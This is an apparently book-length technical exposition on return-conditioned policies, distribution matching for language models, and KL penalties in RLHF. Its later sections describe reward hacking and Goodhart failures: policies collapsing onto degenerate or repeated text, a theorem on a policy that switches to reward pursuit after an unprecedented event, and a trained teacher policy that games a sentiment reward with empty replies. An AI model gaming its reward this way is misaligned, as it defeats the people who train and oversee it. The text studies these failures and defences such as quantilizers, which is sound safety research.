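The planner needs a correct model of its environment. A *decision transformer* needs only recorded runs. It is a neural network that learns to predict the next action from the states and actions so far and from the *return-to-go*, the reward the run went on to collect. To use the network, someone requests a return $R^{\text{target}}$. At each step the network then receives what is still missing,

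$$\hat R_t=R^{\text{target}}-\sum_{t'<t}r_{t'},$$

and takes an action it predicts. The transformer itself isn't essential. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small ordinary network trained in this way matched the decision transformer on most tasks in a standard set of robot benchmarks.

In a deterministic environment, this method has an advantage over matching an average. When asked for a return of 5, the policy imitates runs that each earned 5, not a mixture of 0s and 10s that averages 5. If the network has learned the data perfectly, every run earns 5.

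### A gamble that looks like skill

Random outcomes break this logic. Suppose a safe action always pays 1. A gamble pays 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5. The recorded data contain both actions equally often, and someone requests a return of 1, which the safe action guarantees. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{gamble}\mid \text{return}=1)=\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1}=\frac13 .$$

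The policy therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is $\frac13(-2.5)+\frac23(1)\approx-0.17$. It imitates only the runs that earned 1, which include winning gambles but no losing ones. More data won't help, because the policy has already learned the correct probabilities for those runs.

This example is a simplified version of one by Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*. They prove that a policy trained this way reaches a requested outcome every time only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the odds of what the environment does next. Knowing that a run earned 1 raises the gamble's chance of success from 50% to 100%, so a return of 1 doesn't meet this condition. When an outcome does meet it, the policy always reaches that outcome if it can use the run's whole history and has learned the data perfectly. An earlier version of the theorem didn't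 require memory, but Yang and colleagues found a counterexample.

### Requesting an average instead

Paster and colleagues' fix, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into clusters that reflect the agent's actions rather than its luck. One network assigns the clusters, and another is trained to predict the environment's next state from them. The first is trained to make the clusters useless for that prediction but informative about the agent's actions. ESPER then labels each run with its cluster's average return and trains a policy to act on those labels. In the example above, the safe action would be labeled 1 and the gamble −2.5, so a request for 1 leads only to the safe action.

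They tested ESPER on three tasks:

- **Gambling:** the example above with a second, worse gamble, and 100,000 steps of random play as data.
- **Connect Four:** an otherwise optimal opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. Half the data came from a player who only used that column and hoped to get away with it.
- **2048:** a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle, with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and 5 million steps of data.

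The table shows each method's best average return, with 1 as the maximum. Conservative Q-learning, the comparison method, estimates the expected return of each action.

| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues give conflicting figures for the decision transformer in Connect Four. They list 0.8 in their results table but write that it never averaged more than 0.2, which would be a win rate of 60%. The lower figure is more plausible, since a simpler network trained the same way scored 0.24. The same failure appears in the other two tasks, where the figures don't conflict. On 2048, the decision transformer did no better with all 5 million steps than with 5% of them, as the theory predicts.

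Unlike the coin toss between best and worst, these results are evidence about trained policies. But they show a different failure, because the decision transformer doesn't reach the requested score. ESPER gets much closer to its targets, but it depends on a good model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

ESPER also brings back the weakness of averages. Suppose one action always pays 5, and another pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. A decision transformer asked for 5 would choose the certain 5, because the other action never pays exactly that. ESPER would label both actions 5 and so copy whatever mix of them appears in the data.

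### How later work sees the problem

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) treats the failure as real but attributes it more narrowly to a mismatch between what counts as success when selecting runs and what the evaluation measures. If the two agree, imitating successful runs is a cautious way to improve a policy. In the first gamble, if earning 1 counts as success, the recorded runs succeed 75% of the time and the trained policy succeeds 83% of the time. The policy can still improve too little when actions have little influence on success. If the gamble paid off 99% of the time, the policy would choose the safe action only 50.3% of the time, up from 50%.

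A policy that imitates actions that led to a target return can do worse than the average of its training data. Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a gamble returns 10 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. If both actions are equally common, the data average 3. A policy asked for 10 always gambles and averages 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the general pattern, in which requesting a high return favors actions with a high upper tail rather than a high average.

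Asking for a target return can also fail without randomness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that these methods may perform poorly when a high return requires combining parts of different runs. If one recorded run had a good first half and another had a good second half, neither run earned the return that the two good halves would earn together.

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) also finds that decision transformers miss the returns people request, and sets out to reduce the average miss per run:

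$$\mathbb E\Big[\,\Big|R^{\text{target}}-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big|\,\Big].$$

This measure takes the absolute value of each miss before averaging, so a high return can't cancel a low one. With a target of 5, the coin toss between 0 and 10 has an average miss of 5, while a policy that earns 5 every time has an average miss of 0.

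## Language models trained to hit a set share of outputs

A decision transformer can reach a requested return in a single run, but some targets describe many outputs together, such as a request that half of all biographies be about women. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, trained language models toward such targets using generation with distributional control. They first took GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, and trained it further on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it then wrote were about women.

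### Choosing a target distribution

Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if text $x$ is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The constraint fixes a moment, since the average of φ must be 0.5. Many distributions over texts meet it, and Khalifa and colleagues take the one with the least KL divergence from the reference model $a$, here the GPT-2 that writes biographies. With several features $\phi_i$, the target distribution is

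$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,a(x)\,e^{\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)}.$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula for trajectories, with the reference model's probability as an extra factor. Each weight $\lambda_i$ takes the value that brings its feature's average to the requested level, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If every text has to meet a constraint, the target distribution keeps the texts that meet it, in their original proportions, and gives the rest zero probability.

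Raising the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50% requires $e^{\lambda}\approx 12.5$, so the target multiplies the probability of each biography of a woman relative to each biography of a man by 12.5. It changes nothing else, so if most of the women in the original biographies were actresses, most of the women in the new ones will be too.

Khalifa and colleagues found the weights by drawing 20,000 texts from the reference model, weighting each by $e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x)}$, and adjusting λ until the weighted averages were close to the requested ones. They stopped when the squared error fell below 0.01. For a single constraint, that allows an error of up to ten percentage points, so the target they computed may have contained only about 40% women.

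### Training a model toward the target

The formula can compare two finished texts, but it can't write one. A second stage therefore trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This would be ordinary training on example texts if anyone could draw samples from $p$. Khalifa and colleagues instead draw them from a model $q$ that they do have, and correct for the difference with a weight:

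$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x),\qquad P(x)=a(x)\,e^{\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(x)}.$$

At first $q$ is the reference model, and the weight is 12.5 for a biography of a woman and 1 for a biography of a man. $\pi_\theta$ replaces $q$ whenever it gets closer to the target than $q$. If $q$ writes about women 36.7% of the time, the ratio of the weights falls to about 1.7. Replacing $q$ matters most for rare features, because a fixed $q$ would hardly ever produce texts with them.

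The table gives the results in percent. Each row is a separate training run.

| Requested together | Start | Target | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4 | 50 | 36.7 |
| Art / science / business / sports | 10.9 / 1.5 / 10.9 / 19.5 | 40 / 40 / 10 / 10 | 31.6 / 20.1 / 10.2 / 11.9 |
| Women / sports | 7.4 / 17.5 | 50 / 100 | 31.9 / 92.9 |
| Women / art | 7.4 / 11.4 | 50 / 100 | 36.6 / 88.6 |
| Women / business | 7.4 / 10.1 | 50 / 100 | 37.7 / 82.4 |
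| Women / science | 7.4 / 1.2 | 50 / 100 | 28.8 / 74.7 |

(The paper's text gives 35.6% for the first run instead.) Every share moved toward its target, but the share of women never passed 38%. The loose stopping rule could explain much of that shortfall, but not the one for science, which ended 20 points short in the second run.

Some of the difficulty seems to come from the model itself. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and trained the model directly on those. When the model was best at predicting unseen examples, only 56% of the texts it generated contained the word. That share rose further only as the model began to memorize the training texts.

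### Matched shares, unmatched combinations

Suppose a reference model writes about women 20% of the time and about scientists 20% of the time, but only 1% of its texts are about women scientists. The new targets are 50% women and 50% scientists. A model could meet both by making every scientist a man and everyone else a woman. The distribution that meets both with the least KL divergence from the reference model is less extreme, because it preserves the odds ratio between the two features. Women make up 29% of its scientists and 71% of everyone else, so someone who reads only the science biographies still finds mostly men. Adding "woman scientist" as a third feature with its own target share would fix this.

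Asking for only scientists, half of them women, would also fix the problem, but only if training fully met the science constraint. In the last run in the table, 74.7% of texts were about science and 28.8% were about women, so women could have made up anywhere from 5% to 39% of the scientists. The paper's printed samples include women scientists and philosophers, so there is no sign that training produced the worst combination.

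The features also match their names only roughly. A text counts as female depending on its share of female pronouns, and as science if it contains any word from a list that includes "student". One printed sample introduces an American actress and then calls her "he", so the pronoun rule wouldn't count the text as female.

### One sentence, ten thousand times

A reward scores one text at a time, so Khalifa and colleagues compared their method with reward maximization only on constraints that every text should meet. They tested 17 of these, including containing a given word and being rated very positive by a classifier. The first of three baselines, REINFORCE, gives a reward of 1 to each text that meets the constraint. The second uses $P(x)$ as the reward. The third also rewards meeting the constraint but subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model.

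Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) ran two of these baselines on six such constraints and published the final scores in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. The table averages these scores. Lower variety within a text and higher overlap between texts both indicate more repetition.

| Method | Texts meeting the constraint | KL from reference model | Variety within a text | Overlap between texts |
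|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 7% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 79.6 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 90.5% | 5.9 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Distributional control | 60% | 3.7 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

REINFORCE met every constraint with degenerate text. When the constraint was very positive writing, it produced phrases like "quality performance performance performance". In Khalifa and colleagues' run on the same constraint, the baseline with reward $P(x)$ wrote the same fluent sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples. This is expected, because the policy that maximizes $P(x)$ always writes the most probable text. Even with the KL penalty, two sentences made up 80% of the samples. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar lack of variety with the penalty in 5 of the 17 tasks.

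Because these models were trained, the results are evidence that bad solutions exist and that ordinary training finds them. With a target of 100%, outputs can't offset one another, but the target still doesn't constrain how varied the texts are. The measure of repetition within a text also doesn't detect the collapse onto one good sentence, because that sentence contains no repetition.

The penalized method's KL divergence is about 6 partly because Korbak and colleagues set the algorithm to aim for 6. Its higher score on the constraint is a real advantage, though, and staying close to GPT-2 doesn't fully explain distributional control's lower score. GPT-2 uses a word from the science list in 6% of its texts. A model that matched the target exactly would use one in every text, at a KL divergence of 2.8 from GPT-2. The model trained with distributional control ended at a KL divergence of 2.9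 but used one in only 52% of its texts, about half the increase that an exact match would give.

### Reward maximization as a kind of matching

Korbak and colleagues show that a KL penalty turns reward maximization into distribution matching. If $r(x)$ is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, then

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,a)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_z),\qquad p_z(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,a(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

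This follows from writing out $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_z)$ and substituting the formula for $p_z$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, the policy that maximizes the left side is the one closest to $p_z$. Without the penalty, any distribution over top-scoring texts is optimal, including one that always gives the same sentence.

With a penalty, the reward and β determine the target, so training can go ahead without anyone checking what the target is. A reward of 1 for each biography of a woman and a β of 0.1 give a target with 99.9% women. A reward of 2.53 and a β of 1 give a target with exactly half women, the same target as distributional control, because 2.53 is the λ for that constraint. A penalized reward can therefore aim for a set share, but finding the right reward requires the first stage of distributional control.

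The connection doesn't work in reverse, because the weight $P(x)/\pi_\theta(x)$, which takes the place of a reward in the training formula, has the same average for any policy that can produce every text. Averaging the weight over the policy's own texts cancels each text's probability and leaves $Z$, the total of $P$ over all texts. Korbak and colleagues still borrow a technique from reward maximization. They subtract $Z$ from the weight, so training lowers the probability of texts that the model writes too often. This makes training steadier. With small batches, the model learned to use "amazing" in half its texts after a million samples, but it never reached that share without the subtraction.

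Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly more general. Some newer methods called distribution matching don't let users specify the distribution. *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that two of them, DMPO and FlowRL, match a distribution that, like $p_z$, comes from a reward.

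### Which divergence to minimize

A penalized reward minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, known as reverse KL, while distributional control minimizes forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$. Both are zero only at the target, so the choice wouldn't matter if training got there. Since it usually doesn't, the choice affects which errors remain. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, compared these two with total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence on 13 tasks. (Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint.)

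Forward KL gives a text the weight $p(x)/\pi(x)$, which is huge when the policy produces that text far less often than the target does. Reverse KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, so it heavily penalizes text that is very unlikely under the target, and the policy concentrates on text that is likely under it. On a task that rewarded positive sentiment, reverse KL produced the most positive and least varied text, and it failed to reduce the other three divergences.

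Forward KL generally kept the most variety but satisfied the preferences least. Its weights also vary widely between samples, which makes training noisy. On the task of including a given word, the other divergences beat forward KL even when Go and colleagues measured the results in forward KL. No divergence was best in every case, but Jensen–Shannon always offered one of the best compromises between preference scores and variety, and Go and colleagues recommend it as a default. The differences persisted in models from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

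Reverse KL reduces the variety of a model's outputs partly because the model can't always represent the target. When Go and colleagues used targets that the model could represent, variety dropped early in training and then recovered.

The constraint leaves the same behavior free whichever divergence is used. In one task, Go and colleagues measured how favorably GPT-2 wrote about Muslims and set the average score for Christians as the target. Training closed about 38% of the gap. Closing it completely would still have constrained only the average score.

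### Five languages for one problem

Meta's *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to solve problems while matching requested shares of languages in its outputs. The model solves math problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and programming problems in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. One target gives each language 20%. The other excludes English and Chinese for math, or Python and C++ for programming, and gives each of the remaining three languages a third.

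For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions. The program counts the solutions in each language and rewards each solution according to how far its language's frequency $\hat P(z)$ is from the target $P^*(z)$. Each divergence gives a different reward. The last two columns show the rewards when the target is 20% for each language and one solution is in Hindi and eight are in English.

| Divergence | Reward for a solution in language $z$ | Hindi | English |
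|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | $P^*(z)-\hat P(z)$ | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| Forward KL | $\dfrac{P^*(z)}{\hat P(z)}-1$ | 2.20 | −0.60 |
| Reverse KL | $\log\dfrac{P^*(z)}{\hat P(z)}$ | 1.16 | −0.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\log\dfrac{P^*(z)+\hat P(z)}{2\hat P(z)}$ | 0.37 | −0.18 |

Training adds this to a reward for correctness, using one of several weightings, and compares each solution's total with the average of its group. By default, Qwen3-4B writes nearly all its math in English and its programs in Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues first trained it on correct solutions in every language, which brought the shares close to uniform.

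They then trained copies of this model on correctness alone, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The language mix drifted on every dataset, and not always toward the language the model had originally preferred. The table compares single-attempt accuracy after RLVR with the range of median accuracies across the four divergences and both targets.

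| Dataset | Where RLVR drifted | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, requested mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school math | Chinese | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| MATH, competition math | Spanish | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| CodeContests, programming | Python | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

Before rounding, matching the mix lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with RLVR. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher. Some loss is expected when the target moves work into languages the model handles less well. Before this training, the model solved 46.5% of the problems it attempted in C++ and 15.1% of those in Go.

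On the math datasets, all four divergences came very close to equal shares. They differed more on the programming target, which excluded Python and C++. Reverse KL left a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.006 from that target, while squared difference left 0.095. If the three permitted languages were evenly balanced, under 2% of programs would still be in Python or C++ with reverse KL, and about 25% with squared difference.

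Reverse KL had the closest fit in five of the six combinations of dataset and target. But in a simpler test, where the model only had to name one of five items, such as an ocean, forward KL fit best in every comparison. Kulkarni and colleagues don't know which difference between the tasks reversed the order. The measure of fit in the simpler test counts only valid answers, so a model can score well even if it also gives many invalid ones. When the prompt didn't list the options and the target excluded two of them, forward KL had the best fit, but 24% of the model's answers weren't among the five valid ones.

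### Easy problems in Hindi

The reported shares pool the answers to 200 problems, so they don't show which problems the model answered in which language. A model could answer 40 problems only in Hindi, another 40 only in French, and so on, and still match the target mix exactly. If it kept Hindi for the easy problems, its Hindi would look better than it is. On GSM8K, accuracy in Hindi rose from 60.5% to between 65.9% and 70.6%. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that such gains don't measure skill alone, because each trained model chooses which problems to answer in Hindi.

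In principle, the training objective doesn't allow the model to sort problems by language. It counts languages separately for each problem, so a model that matched the target exactly would use all five languages equally often on every problem. A model can still sort problems if it falls short of that match while its pooled shares look right. Kulkarni and colleagues also describe a version that pools the counts over a batch of problems during training. In that version, a model could sort problems by language even with a perfect score.

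A model could also fill part of its Hindi quota with wrong answers. One tested setting put 30% of the reward on the language mix. With that setting and forward KL, in the group with one Hindi solution and eight English ones, a wrong Hindi solution gets a reward of 0.66 and a correct English one gets 0.52. An alternative reward applies the language adjustment only to correct solutions, but it didn't consistently improve the match to the target mix. Accuracy was broadly similar across the four divergences, so forward KL's larger bonuses don't seem to have done much extra harm.

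### A language that drops out

Only solutions the model writes receive a reward. If none of the 16 solutions to a problem is in Hindi, nothing directly raises the probability of Hindi, however large its target share. A model that uses Hindi 2% of the time writes no Hindi solution for 72% of problems. At 0.2%, that rises to 97%. If all 16 solutions are in the same language, they get the same language reward, so subtracting the group's average removes it and the model is trained only on correctness.

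Forward KL is supposed to help here, since its reward grows without limit as a requested language becomes rare. But with 16 samples, a language that appears at all has a measured frequency of at least 1/16, so for a target of 20% the reward is at most 2.2.

In practice, some runs did reduce a requested language to less than 2% of solutions, even though training had started with all five in use. Kulkarni and colleagues say that keeping enough exploration to recover such languages is an unsolved problem. Larger groups would help, but the model would need to write about 150 solutions per problem, instead of 16, to have a 95% chance of producing even one in a language it uses 2% of the time.

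## Staying close to a reference model: the KL penalty and rare outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its replies. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, gives each reply $x$ a score $r(x)$. It learns to predict people's choices, usually by assuming that they prefer reply $x$ to reply $y$ with probability $e^{r(x)}/(e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)})$. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score.

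The reward model was trained on a limited range of text, and its scores can be badly wrong on other text. To keep the policy near familiar text, developers subtract from the reward a penalty for the policy's KL divergence from a reference model, usually the language model before this training. The penalty is an average over outputs, so, as with average return, policies that behave very differently can have the same value.

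### The policy that the penalty favors

Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to output $x$, and β the strength of the penalty. By Korbak and colleagues' identity, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,a(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. An output that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero. For any other output, each increase of β in its reward multiplies its odds by $e$.

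Real training only approximates this optimum. Programs can't sum the KL divergence over all possible texts, so they estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, point out that adding the sampled log ratio directly to the loss gives no penalty on average, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi(x)$ under π is zero. When they trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters this way, training became unstable at several penalty strengths. Subtracting the same log ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient, and training with this method stayed stable.

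### One output in a million

Suppose the reference model produces some bad output with probability one in a million. A policy that produces it 10% of the time, and scales everything else down in proportion, has a KL divergence from the reference model of

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 1.15-0.09=1.06.$$

KL divergence is measured here in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A policy that drops the worst 65% of the reference model's outputs and keeps the rest in proportion has almost the same KL divergence, because $-\log 0.35\approx1.05$. We can't tell from the KL divergence alone which of these policies we have.

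Other limits constrain the bad output more tightly. A chi-squared budget of 1 lets its probability rise to about 0.1%, and capping every output at ten times its original probability holds it to 0.001%. Chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL divergence because it averages the probability ratio itself, which is 100,000 when the bad output has a probability of 10%, while KL averages the ratio's logarithm, which is 11.5.

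These budgets aren't equivalent, though, so part of the difference comes from the numbers I happened to choose for them.

We can compare the limits more fairly by setting each one to let a common output rise from 10% to 40%, then applying it to the rare output.

| Limit | A 10% output can rise to | A one-in-a-million output can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.31 | 40% | 3.3% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | 40% | 0.1% |
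| No output more than 4 times as likely | 40% | 0.0004% |

KL is still the loosest for the rare output, by a factor of 33 over chi-squared.

The bad output won't necessarily become common just because the KL budget allows it. Under the optimum $\pi^*$, its probability reaches 10% only if its reward exceeds that of everything else by about 11.6β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, its probability stays at or below about 2%. With β at 0.05, the same reward range could raise it to 99.8%. A bounded reward therefore keeps the bad output rare only if β is large enough relative to the reward's range.

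### Errors with heavy tails

If the reward has no bound, a small KL divergence may guarantee very little. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as true utility plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0.$$

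Their theorem shows that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from that model is arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof picks a threshold $t$ and scales up all outputs with rewards above it until their total probability is $c/t$. They contribute at least $c$ to the average reward, because each is worth more than $t$. The KL divergence is at most about

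$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\Pr(X>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression goes to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the reward exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, for $x$ of at least 1, and take $c=10$.

| Threshold | Probability above it, reference | Probability above it, policy | Gain in average reward | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
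| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 | $10^{5}$ |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 | $10^{8}$ |

The more extreme policy is closer to the reference model in KL divergence but much further from it in chi-squared divergence. If the reward had an exponential tail, $e^{-x}$, a reward gain of about 10 would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

When the error has a heavy tail and the utility a light one, these policies get enormous rewards while their average utility is no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem rules out an improvement in utility but doesn't establish a catastrophic loss. It also proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of policies can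 also score highly, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

They also prove a converse. If error and utility are independent, both have light tails and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. The weak point is the independence assumption. If the reward model makes errors only on mediocre outputs, strong selection for reward can favor mediocre outputs whose errors happen to raise their reward, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality.

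### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

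Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, a policy could gain far more reward by keeping only the highest-scoring 1 in about 630,000 of Llama's outputs, so this particular exploit is an inefficient way to raise reward under a KL penalty.

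This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. But the search covered a tiny part of the space, and the tests measured the reward rather than its error. Light tails also don't explain why people observe *overoptimization*, in which true quality falls as training pushes the reward up. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility aren't independent in practice.

Bounding the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can introduce a new error. For example, if a stock-trading agent's rewards are clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward, so the agent has no added incentive to avoid ruin.

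### A model of a person is not the person

So far we have assumed that the reference model is trustworthy. In practice it is usually a learned predictor of human text, and a policy that stays close to the predictor may not be close to the humans. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

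Suppose a human never insults anyone, and a predictor trained on that human gives insults a probability of 1%. The predictor is good by the usual standard, since the KL divergence from human to predictor is only 0.01 nats. If a policy insults people 10% of the time, the KL divergence from policy to predictor is 0.14 nats, while the divergence from policy to human is infinite.

More data about the human would lower the 1%, but only in familiar situations. The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable explanation of the human's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program has a slightly longer variant, with Δ extra bits, that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on acts to maximize reward.

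No data can distinguish the two programs until the event happens, so the longer versions keep at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the predictor's belief. A policy that switches to pursuing reward at that event therefore has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the predictor, however long it runs afterwards. If the event and the goal together take 30 extra bits to describe, a total KL budget of 21 nats is enough to allow the switch.

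The bound doesn't depend on how much the human demonstrated. More demonstrations only leave fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, and the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem is worrying if near-maximal reward is dangerous, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. It also assumes a predictor that nobody can build.

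### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens with a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without RLHF, played the student and also served as the reference model. The teacher's reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The policy had a fixed total KL budget for each 256-token transcript.

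With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty replies, after which Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it gave empty replies only part of the time.

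A policy that always did something found in one of every 22,000 real conversations would have a KL divergence of 10 nats from the real data. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy was probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained model's transcript above the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

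In this experiment, ordinary training did find a bad policy within the KL budget. The experiment isn't a full test of the theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. But it does show why the average KL per token is a poor guide. Twenty nats over 256 tokens is less than 0.1 nats per token. When the conversations were longer and the total budget stayed the same, silence was just as common at 10 nats and more common at 20.

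### Asking for help when the predictions disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed an imitator in 2022 that avoids the problem in theory. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives 60% and 40%, the imitator takes A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, and asks the human for help the remaining 10%.

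If the true human is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. It follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator})\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{human}),$$

so a KL budget measured from the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the human. An action that the human would never take stays at zero. The set contains the true human with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the threshold for dropping a model is low enough.

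This approach requires human attention, because a person has to answer the imitator's questions. Cohen and colleagues restate the guarantee that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The imitator can therefore ask with a probability above 10% at only finitely many steps. The total number of questions can still be infinite, since a probability that falls like $t^{-0.4}$ satisfies the guarantee. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. An ensemble of networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues don't recommend relying on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers the whole set.

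### Capping the probability ratio

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to a maximizer, limits every output separately. It ranks the reference model's outputs by reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in the reference model's proportions. No output becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any cost $c(x)$ that is never negative,

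$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[c]=\sum_x\pi(x)\,c(x)\le\frac1q\sum_x a(x)\,c(x)=\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{a}[c].$$

A quantilizer with $q$ at 10% makes any output at most ten times as likely as it is under the reference model, so a one-in-a-million bad output rises to at most one in 100,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows which outputs are harmful. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference model is 2.3 nats, and another policy with the same divergence could produce the bad output 20% of the time.

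The tenfold cap also limits the quantilizer's expected reward to the average of the reference model's best tenth. The bound is only as good as the reference model. If a learned predictor insults people 1% of the time, a quantilizer based on it may do so 10% of the time. The cap has to apply to whole runs, because a tenfold cap at each of 20 steps could make a run up to $10^{20}$ times as likely as under the reference model.

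Making $q$ smaller doesn't always help. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, the average utility of outputs above a reward threshold returns to its original level as the threshold keeps rising.

### Penalizing where the policy goes

An agent that acts over many steps can stay close to the reference policy in every situation and still reach very different states, as the learner in CLIFF did with one rare wrong move. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore penalizes the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures instead of the KL divergence between action probabilities.

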